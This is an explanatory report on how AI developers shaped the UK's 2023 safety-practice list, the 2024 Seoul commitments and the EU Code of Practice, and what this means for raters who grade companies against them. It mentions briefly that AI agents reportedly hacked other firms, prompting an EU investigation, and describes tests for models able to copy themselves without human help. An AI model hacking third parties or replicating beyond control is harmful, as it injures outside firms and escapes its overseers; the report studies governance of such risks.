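# How AI developers shaped government guidance on frontier AI safety, and what follows for grading them against it

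## What the guidance is, who grades against it, and how influence can be shown

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer biology questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. EU law calls such a company a provider. Since 2023, most of these companies have published a safety framework, a document that explains how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A typical framework names the abilities that worry the company (such as help with a biological weapon or with breaking into computer networks), the test results that would count as a warning, and the safeguards that must then be in place before work on the model continues.

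In negotiated guidance, officials, or experts working for them, settle the wording of a government-backed text on safety practice with the companies it addresses. The main texts on frontier AI safety all fit that description to some degree.

Raters are organisations outside government and industry that score developers' safety practice. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, gives companies letter grades, and SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores their safety frameworks. A government text is an obvious standard for raters to use because it is public, applies to every company alike, and is hard for a company that helped shape it to call unfair. But if companies influenced the text to match what they already did, a good score against it is weaker evidence of good safety practice than it seems.

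### Three texts and their legal force

The oldest of the three main texts is the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, five days before the first international AI Safety Summit. It lists nine processes, from setting risk thresholds to auditing training data, for what the government called "a very small number of AI organisations". The text has no legal force. The government offered the list as a "potential menu", said it should not be read as policy that must be enacted, and left companies to judge which items applied to them. The government acknowledged that it had worked on the text with companies, research institutes, academics and civil society.

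The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and sixteen companies signed at the outset. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025, that defined the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The commitments apply only to the companies that signed. They are promises to the public, and no regulator can fine a company for breaking one.

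Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU Code) with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

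The Code is voluntary, but Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, impose binding duties. A provider that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets those duties, and the European Commission then concentrates on checking whether the provider keeps to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way. The Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) suggests that it could compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, so even a company that refuses to sign may end up measuring itself against the Code. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

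The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, has been able to enforce the Act's duties on providers since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm bulletin, 2026). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

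The Office quickly used its new powers, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He infers from the requests that the Office expects a company either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the recipients.

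The first hard case is approaching. In October 2026, Constantin relayed a Euronews report that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms, and added that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency, citing Bloomberg, reported that the two companies were still only "expected" to face EU investigations (*Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026), which suggests that the formal stage had not yet begun.

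### Floors, ceilings and two sorts of grade

The EU Code's floor, meaning the least it requires, is higher for procedure than for the level of safety. According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory's safety framework must sort risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. The framework must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far, and make someone responsible for each part of the work. But the signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, so the level of safety depends a good deal on the company.

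That difference matters when someone grades developers. A compliance grade measures how much of an agreed text a developer fulfils. An adequacy grade measures how far the developer's practice would keep risk acceptable, regardless of what governments have asked. The two grades can differ, because a developer might skip a required form and still run its models safely, or complete every form and run them unsafely.

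Grading companies only on whether they follow guidance creates a ceiling problem: nothing they do beyond the guidance can raise their grade, and readers may take full marks as proof of adequate safety. Suppose the guidance recommends external evaluation, the testing of a model by people independent of its developer, before each major release but leaves the details open. One company gives outside testers two days with a finished model. Another gives them three months, an early version without its safeguards, and the right to publish what they find. Both companies get full marks because both followed the guidance.

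The ceiling problem would exist even without industry influence, because any fixed list has an end. Industry influence adds a second worry, that the companies being graded helped decide where the list ends. Raters and their critics disagree over whether raters should respond by asking for more than governments did. That debate can't progress much until someone establishes how much influence the companies had.

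### Capture, and the channels it might use

This danger is usually called regulatory capture, in which rules are steered toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire their own regulation and have it run for their benefit. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies that view to technology law and warns that the largest firms are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. In Stigler's version, established firms want strict rules because they keep newcomers out.

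*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the most useful study of how this might work in AI, defines capture more broadly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes bad rules that officials arrived at unaided and good rules that companies lobbied for. The influence can be lobbying to weaken a rule as well as lobbying to burden rivals.

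Wei and three co-authors held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, and four of the interviews covered EU and British civil society. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of 15 ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time. Six of the 15 came up in seven or more interviews.

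| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies frame the problem and promote their own practices and metrics as the default | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, meet officials privately and speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold or selectively release what they know | 9 |
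| Status | Officials defer to people with technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or what news outlets carry | 7 |

Interviewees rarely raised cruder methods. Four thought donations and gifts important, and one mentioned deliberate obstruction of procedure. Most worried that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is Stigler's classic version of capture. One former congressional staffer described a mixed motive that bears directly on floors. A large company may want the law to codify what it already does, because it then avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up. A floor set that way would require changes only from companies that lag behind.

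The counts are a decent guide to where influence might be found, but they do not measure how much any channel changed any text. The sample is small and relies heavily on referrals and people the researchers could reach. The interviewees chose from a list they were given, and they were talking mainly about American policy before the Seoul commitments or the EU Code existed. Most of them did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured then, and Wei and colleagues caution against declaring it captured while the debates continue.

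Later work has added to the catalogue but has not closed that gap. Researchers from Edinburgh, Dublin, Delft and Carnegie Mellon reviewed news coverage of large AI-focused events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News stories are good evidence that companies use a tactic, but reporters usually can't see whether it worked.

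### Four kinds of evidence

The claim that developers changed a piece of guidance is a causal one. Four kinds of evidence can support it: developers' access to the drafters, their recorded requests, changes in the text, and signs that the change would not have happened otherwise.

Access means who met the people drafting the guidance, how often, and how early. Industry can have far more of it than other groups. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry organisations had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. One of their interviewees said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. Figures like these show only an opportunity to influence officials, who can attend many meetings and concede nothing.

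Requests on record are consultation replies, position papers, letters, leaked drafts and, for the EU Code, the companies' lobby papers. They show what a company was willing to put in writing, which can differ widely from what it wanted. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The lack of a recorded request is therefore weak evidence that a company didn't want a change.

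Comparing successive drafts shows what changed in the text. If a company asks for a clause to be removed and the next draft lacks it, that alone does not prove that the request caused the removal. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They draw on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. They also review research on American rulemaking, where the record is unusually full because agencies must invite and consider public comments on proposed rules. Some of that research finds that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules, but computational studies of large numbers of comments find, at best, weak links between what commenters request and what the rules end up containing. Even an agency's explicit reply to a comment is poor evidence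 of influence. In one analysis of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, apparently to build a record that would stand up in court.

A developer can meet the drafters, ask for a change and get it without having caused it. Suppose a first draft requires external evaluation of every model. A developer meets the drafters ten times and asks in writing for an exemption for models similar to ones already tested, and the final text contains that exemption. But an association of small firms may have asked for the same thing. The drafters may have learned that there were too few qualified testers, or their lawyers may have told them that the underlying statute would not support a duty covering every model. They may even have put that duty in the first draft so that they could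 concede it later. In each of these cases, the exemption would have appeared without the ten meetings.

Evidence that the change would not have happened otherwise has to rule out such rival explanations. A drafter might explain on the record why the clause was removed. Developers might have been the only commenters who asked for the change, with all the others opposed. A company might have threatened to withhold its signature, and the drafters might have given way within days, with nothing else happening in between. Or a parallel text, written without the companies' involvement, might have kept the clause. None of these is conclusive, and drafters have their own reasons for remembering events in a certain way. This is also the scarcest kind of evidence, since it tends to come from private conversations. Often the strongest justified verdict on a particular clause will be "consistent with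 influence".

Comparing drafts can also mislead by missing influence, because agenda-setting, the channel that interviewees named most often, happens before a first draft exists. If companies have already persuaded officials that safety means a certain kind of framework with a certain kind of threshold, the opening draft will contain that idea, nobody will need to lobby for it, and a comparison of drafts will show no change. Several of the experts had this in mind when they discussed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023. One said that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation.

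### When influence helps

Proving that developers caused a change would not show that the change was bad. Developers have knowledge that drafters need, because they have run the tests, watched safeguards fail and seen what a model can do months before anyone outside. The UK government wanted risk thresholds tied to observations specific enough for different observers to agree on whether a model had crossed one, and officials probably could not write such thresholds without asking the people who run the tests. The government also conceded that some practices on its list might turn out to be technically infeasible. A company that points out such a practice before it becomes a requirement influences the text in a way that benefits the public. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and information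 about what companies are doing.

This knowledge usually comes mixed with self-interested arguments. The former congressional staffer in the same study recalled a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials to testify, and they offered real expertise along with points that suited the company. Businesses may also share less evidence than the argument from expertise implies. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall, while those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. Citations are only one form of evidence, and a developer's most valuable knowledge may be unpublished. Still, officials may have to ask developers directly for what they know, and then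 find someone outside the industry who can check the answer.

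## The UK's 2023 list of safety practices

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then Britain's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI developers to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection, an American start-up, followed soon afterwards. The government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October too.

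That timing limits how much the replies can have shaped the list. The UK government had asked the companies to cover nine areas of safety, which match the list's nine processes one for one, so officials had probably settled the headings before the companies answered. The recommendations under each heading could still have changed, because officials had several weeks to discuss them with companies.

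The UK government said that many leading companies had already committed to six of the nine practices in July 2023, the month of the White House commitments. These covered model testing, information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, labelling of AI-generated material and safety research. A seventh, responsible capability scaling, closely resembles a policy that Anthropic published in September. Officials presented only the remaining two, monitoring for misuse and controls on training data, as additions to what companies had promised. The government described itself as "merely detailing the current suite available". It said it had "collaborated and engaged with" companies and others throughout, but did not say who had contributed what.

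### Responsible capability scaling and its sources

Scaling here means making models more capable, usually by training them with more computing power. A responsible scaling policy is a safety framework under which a company stops scaling when tests show that its safeguards are no longer enough.

The idea of responsible scaling policies came from ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and has since become the non-profit METR. ARC Evals published its proposal on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic adopted the first such policy with substantial help from the team. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the design.

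Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the American levels for handling dangerous germs. It put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would need security good enough to make theft by criminals or terrorists unlikely. It would release the model only if expert testers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

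A pause works only if the company notices the danger in time, so Anthropic promised to test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computing power. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at about one-sixth of the dangerous level. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, for example, the warning should come at 100. A model that narrowly avoids the warning at 99 units would be tested again by 396, still well below 600.

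The British section on capability scaling has the same skeleton, with some parts weaker and others stronger.

| Element | METR proposal | Anthropic policy | UK government list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Catastrophic risks | Damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | All plausible and consequential risks |
| Thresholds | Specific observations that would make further scaling unsafe | Defined for level 3; level 4 to follow before level 3 training | Specific, testable observations, set in consultation with outsiders |
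| Early warning | Procedures to catch warning signs promptly | Tests at every fourfold increase and every three months, with a sixfold buffer | Lower "buffer" thresholds and repeated tests, with no numbers |
| Pause | Company says whether it is prepared to pause | Company commits to pause and plans its finances for it | Company prepares to pause and makes plans for affected customers |
| Outside scrutiny | Stakeholders can verify compliance and third parties can criticise | Results go to the board and a trust, and to the public where possible | Company informs government at set points and allows external verification |

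The wording suggests that UK officials borrowed from Anthropic and ARC Evals. They warned about "overshooting" thresholds and recommended buffers against it, as Anthropic had a month before, and their call for specific observations resembles one from ARC Evals. But their version was less precise. They left out Anthropic's fourfold and sixfold figures, and they advised developers to prepare to pause, where Anthropic had committed to pausing.

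The government wanted companies to tell the state more than Anthropic had committed to telling it. Under the list, a company would give the authorities details of a model and its planned computing power before training began, and justify why the training run was safe enough. It would inform them again when the model reached a threshold and before releasing it. Anthropic also planned to forecast a model's abilities before each training run, but the forecasts were meant for people such as its executives and board. None of its eight procedural commitments required it to report test results to a government. No other company had published a scaling policy at the time, so the government's requests went beyond every published one.

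Officials were also more demanding about external evaluation. They recommended giving outside testers enough time, versions of the model without safeguards, the ability to retrain it, and permission to share their findings within limits. But the list was optional, so a company could ignore its more demanding parts without breaking any promise.

### Which way the influence ran

When Anthropic announced its policy, it said it hoped to provide "useful inspiration to policymakers". Five weeks later, the government's guidance contained much of what Anthropic had written. The dates might suggest that the government copied the policy, but they don't prove it.

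Yet Anthropic also said its policy was partly inspired by "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. ARC Evals cited a speech and tweets by Donelan among existing discussions of responsible scaling. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the government's request, Anthropic welcomed British advocacy of the idea and said that its own support for such protocols had motivated its policy. Officials were evidently discussing responsible scaling in public before the end of September, perhaps before Anthropic's policy appeared.

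The idea could also have reached the government more directly, through Christiano. On 19 September, the day Anthropic's policy took effect, Donelan told Parliament that Christiano was joining the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's new team of AI safety experts. Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary records, carries the statement. ARC Evals had credited Christiano with much of the idea, so one of its main sources was advising the government while his colleagues advised Anthropic. The final text would look much the same whether the drafters took the idea from him, ARC Evals or Anthropic.

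The resemblance is good evidence that the drafters drew on a small circle of people, but much weaker evidence that a developer steered them. ARC Evals was a non-profit that wanted regulation as well as voluntary policies. But it worked closely with Anthropic and had tested the company's models, so it wasn't wholly independent.

In *Figuring on Biggering*, published in summit week, Jack Stilgoe, an academic who studies how governments handle new technologies, called responsible capability scaling a lesson in why governments can't simply import companies' framing into policy. He argued that the people building AI may be the worst placed to judge its risks, because every incentive encourages them to put off a proper assessment. He also thought that the main dangers of scale come from how a technology spreads through society. A single car endangers the people near it, but thousands of cars clog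 a city and force its redesign. Testing a single model for dangerous abilities would miss harms of that second kind. The list partly addresses this objection by including tests for bias and other social harms and repeated checks after release, but its thresholds still depend mainly on what a model can do.

### Access before and during the summit

The government began formal talks with other countries and "a number of frontier AI organisations" on 4 September. One of its five published aims for the summit was to identify the safety measures that individual companies should take, which the list covers. In a statement on 19 September, Donelan called industry collaboration the "backbone" of the British approach to shared AI safety. The taskforce already had partnerships with leading AI companies and non-profits.

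None of the seven advisers Donelan named to its advisory board, however, represented a frontier developer. They were Christiano, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, three senior national security officials, a former head of the body representing Britain's medical colleges, and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was also the Prime Minister's representative for the summit. If companies shaped the list, they probably did so through direct talks with officials.

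Clifford said that only 100 people could attend the summit because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. On the second day, nine developers joined a session with a group of like-minded governments. A week later, Clifford told MPs that the nine were the seven companies that had made the first White House commitments, the French company Mistral, and a company run by Elon Musk (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). All nine agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Donelan had also expected some agreement with companies on capability scaling, according to a Times report reposted as Storyfa's *AI needs smoke alarm for safety, say ministers*, but companies did not jointly promise to publish scaling policies until the Seoul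 summit the following May.

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, Britain's main union federation, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the largest American union federation also signed. In the letter, which the TUC published in full, the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" and described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited". They objected that the agenda favoured remote dangers over present ones, such as algorithms firing workers, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police using discredited software to predict crime. They wrote that the companies building frontier systems were the ones seeking to shape the rules.

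Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for digital technologies, told the same committee that press reports had "massively oversold" the divide between groups worried about present harms and those worried about future ones. He said that civil society organisations had attended, that the government had published their names, and that officials had also held events with the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK. Because techUK is the technology industry's trade association, its inclusion is weak evidence of outreach beyond industry. Mian said officials had worked with "quite a small set of organisations" for technical expertise. Ministers later said that hundreds of British stakeholders had been consulted before the summit, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

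Both sides were discussing the summit, and neither account establishes who influenced the list. The letter appeared three days after the list and did not mention it. Some of the harms the letter described also come from employers, lenders and police forces, whom the list did not address. Wider consultation might have changed the summit's subject without changing much in the list's section on scaling.

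There is no public evidence that would show whether developers caused the section on scaling to be written as it was. The government named no authors for the section, published no earlier draft and did not say what each company had asked for. It also did not make clear whether Christiano or anyone else on the advisory board worked on the text. Without drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether officials first wrote a firm commitment to pause and then softened it, or never considered one. Developers certainly had access, and the text contains ideas that one of them had already published. That fits agenda-setting, but the case for it rests on the similarity of the ideas and the timing.

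### Why the government worked with the companies

Ministers mainly argued that they did not yet know enough to legislate. Sunak said in a speech on 26 October that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reported that he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. He wanted to build expertise inside government first. Time was also short. Clifford told MPs that he expected developers to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as those already in use.

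Mian cited commercial pressure to release models quickly, and the problem of companies "marking their own homework", as reasons for creating the AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test models itself. But the institute needed the companies' consent to do so. Three leading developers had agreed over the summer to give the government access to their models, under contracts that Clifford described as hugely complex. He conceded that companies could "in theory" walk away from the testing agreement reached at the summit. A government that depends on voluntary access has a reason to avoid guidance that the companies would reject.

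The UK government also had commercial reasons. In its *Secretary of State speech to AI Fringe*, Donelan presented Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to open their first non-US offices in Britain as an endorsement of a "pro-innovation, pro-business, pro-safety" approach. After the summit, she argued for the list by telling MPs that publishing the companies' policies alongside a "catalogue" of possible ones would ensure "a race to the top" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Outside reviewers had already scored six of the companies against the list.

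Britain could have regulated instead, but it had less power over the companies than larger governments did. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain lacks both America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's ability to shape markets. They add that the government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most advanced AI but had not done so by July 2025. The gap in knowledge was a good reason to begin with voluntary guidance, but it became a weaker reason to keep relying on that guidance as the institute gained experience.

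### The objection to scaling itself

A more basic criticism appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as the summit opened. The government had asked companies how they would scale responsibly, and the critic objected that this assumed they would scale. The critic thought there was no responsible way to scale, because any technical progress toward AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk. The critic also thought the request put the burden of proof in the wrong place, since companies would continue by default until a test showed they should stop, when they should have needed a compelling reason to continue at all.

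The critic thought that most of the nine requests seemed reasonable, and that a company that wrote down its conditions for pausing had at least taken a first step. But the government had left out independent assessment of how much risk each company was creating. It also had no plan for when leading companies stopped and smaller groups were close behind them.

The government does not seem to have answered this criticism, but supporters of scaling policies had already replied to similar ones. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay posted on 14 October, argued that calls for a pause were too vague to act on, while a scaling policy gave people a concrete rule to support, since a company could proceed only if its test results allowed it. ARC Evals argued that people who fear catastrophe and people who think it too early to worry can accept the same policy, because it stops development if dangerous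 abilities appear and permits it if they don't. After readers complained, METR edited the proposal on 26 October to say that scaling policies were no substitute for regulation. According to a note, some readers had also worried that conditional pauses would replace an immediate global one, if that could be achieved.

This defence depends on tests detecting danger early enough, as ARC Evals openly stated. The British list gives some reason to doubt that they will. Officials wrote that it was unlikely anyone could define observations that would reliably catch every identified risk, and they advised companies to use forecasts and unexpected findings as well. If tests can miss a dangerous ability, a rule that permits scaling until a test detects danger will sometimes let companies scale too far.

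The UK government came closest to reversing the burden of proof when it recommended that companies justify a training run to the authorities before starting it, by arguing that the model would be safe enough to build. But officials had no power to stop the run, so a company could go ahead even if it failed to persuade them.

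## The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British list advised companies to prepare for a pause but did not commit them to one. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies went further and promised that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. But each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

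### The eight commitments

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text contains eight numbered commitments. Most of them use "will" for the main duty and the weaker "should" for the details of how to carry it out.

Under Commitment I, companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Assessments should also take account of tests by independent evaluators and by the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, again "as appropriate". Each company decides what is appropriate, so it can skip external evaluation if it sees fit, and nobody has the job of overruling it.

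Commitment II covers the thresholds on which the promise to stop depends. Each company will set out the point at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The wording doesn't specify who decides this, but in practice the company does, because it writes the framework. Home governments and other "trusted actors" should have input as appropriate, but they have no power to approve or reject the result. The company should explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It may define a threshold by model capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

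Companies have used this freedom to set quite different thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company halts development of a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Meta's 2025 thresholds, which METR quotes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. A model that gave an expert the same dangerous help as a rival's product might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's, though either threshold would satisfy Commitment II.

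Commitment III requires companies to explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, but lets them decide which ones to use. Its examples are changing a model's behaviour and protecting the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a thief would need to copy those models.

The promise to stop is in Commitment IV. Companies will set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and will continue only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below it. If no safeguards can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise does not include the qualifiers "should" or "as appropriate", and it does constrain a company that has set a clear threshold and sees a model cross it. But a company that doesn't want to stop can set the threshold high, judge its safeguards sufficient, or conclude that the model falls just short, all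 without breaking the promise as written.

In Commitments V and VI, companies commit to keep investing in their ability to meet the first four commitments and to assign people and "sufficient resources" to the work, but neither commitment sets a minimum.

Under Commitment VII, companies agree to tell the public how they carry out the other commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself, and it should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate. Commitment VIII requires a company to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its risks and its framework, so a company could fulfil it by explaining that none of them do.

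The preamble also lets companies' approaches to paragraphs I to VIII "evolve in the future", provided that they announce the changes and give reasons. This may be the most important source of flexibility in the commitments. Those paragraphs include the promise to stop, so on a literal reading a company may revise even its firmest commitment if it does so openly.

An outsider can therefore check whether a company has published a framework, included thresholds in it, and explained any changes to it. Checking whether a model's risks stayed below the thresholds would require access that the commitments do not guarantee to anyone.

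### Where the wording came from

The preamble also commits companies to eight "current best practices", which repeat the White House voluntary commitments of July 2023 almost word for word. They are internal and external testing, information sharing, security for model weights, rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated material, public reports on what models can and can't do, research on societal risks, and work on the world's greatest challenges. The seven companies that made the original White House commitments (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all signed in Seoul, so this part added little to what they had already promised.

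The Seoul commitments were slightly less demanding on testing than the White House commitments. The White House commitment on testing covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and "broader societal effects", according to the summary in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). The Seoul version covers "severe and novel threats". This narrower scope suits a text about severe risks, but it leaves out some of the present harms that British civil society groups had wanted on the agenda in 2023.

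Unlike the White House list, the Seoul commitments included thresholds and a promise to stop work on a dangerous model. Those ideas came from companies' own frameworks. Ritchie and colleagues write that the commitments drew inspiration from the frameworks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The UK list had recommended much the same structure, but the Seoul commitments were stronger in some places and weaker in others.

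The Seoul text is stronger than the British advice on when companies should stop developing or deploying a model, but weaker on outside scrutiny. British officials had wanted companies to notify the government at set points. In Seoul, companies promised only to share details with their home governments as appropriate. The Seoul text also leaves out the British advice to give outside testers enough time and access.

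Companies with frameworks gave up little by accepting that stronger promise. Anthropic, for example, had already committed to pausing. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of global affairs, welcoming the Seoul text as a step toward "broader implementation" of practices like OpenAI's own framework. Her statement is consistent both with the mixed motive that the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, of leaving the expense to competitors, and with a sincere wish that competitors would be more careful.

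### What is known about the negotiation

The British and South Korean governments published no drafts of the commitments, and no participant seems to have published an account of who proposed which clause.

The closest thing to a first-hand description of the drafting is a remark in the same press release by Lee Jong-Ho, then South Korea's science minister. He welcomed commitments "established by global AI companies in collaboration with the governments" of the two countries, which suggests that the companies did most of the writing. In its own part of the release, the UK government wrote that the two governments had "secured" the commitments from the companies, which implies that the governments asked for them. Both descriptions could be true if officials drafted the text and companies edited it, or the reverse.

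On 14 May, a week before the summit, Michelle Donelan also met more than 50 senior industry representatives at a techUK event to discuss their hopes for Seoul, according to a techUK page that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The text of the commitments was probably close to final by then, and there is no evidence that the meeting affected it.

Any further evidence of influence has to come from the wording. Makanju said OpenAI was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops, which the preamble addresses in its clause on change. This shows that OpenAI liked the clause, but not that it asked for it. Officials had their own reasons for flexible language. The science was immature, as they had acknowledged in the UK list, and a single text had to suit companies based in countries with very different laws. The evidence shows only that the loose phrases are consistent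 with developer influence.

One kind of influence can be shown without minutes, however. Signing was voluntary, so any company could refuse to sign over a clause it found unacceptable. The governments could have gone ahead without a company that objected, but they wanted a long and varied list of signatories. The final text could therefore contain only what all sixteen companies would accept.

### The arguments in 2024

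Supporters valued the list of signatories. It included Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea, alongside the big American developers. Companies from so many places had never before agreed to the same promises on AI safety. The promises were also public and had a deadline, so anyone could see which companies missed it.

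Yoshua Bengio, who had advised the British taskforce, particularly welcomed the commitment to halt models that present extreme risks, but said the voluntary promise "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Two others praised the commitments for what they might lead to. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they laid a foundation for domestic regulation.

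Critics doubted that the commitments would achieve much. Jamie Moles of the cybersecurity firm ExtraHop said in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* that the text felt like "a classic case of empty promises", with vague principles far removed from the harmful uses of AI already happening. Much of the text is vague, as he says, but the promise to stop is specific enough for a company to break. The problem with that promise is that each company sets its own threshold and judges itself against it.

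Critics could also cite companies' recent record. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico had reported in April 2024 that three leading developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the early access to models they had agreed to at Bletchley. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given those delays, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and answered neither question.

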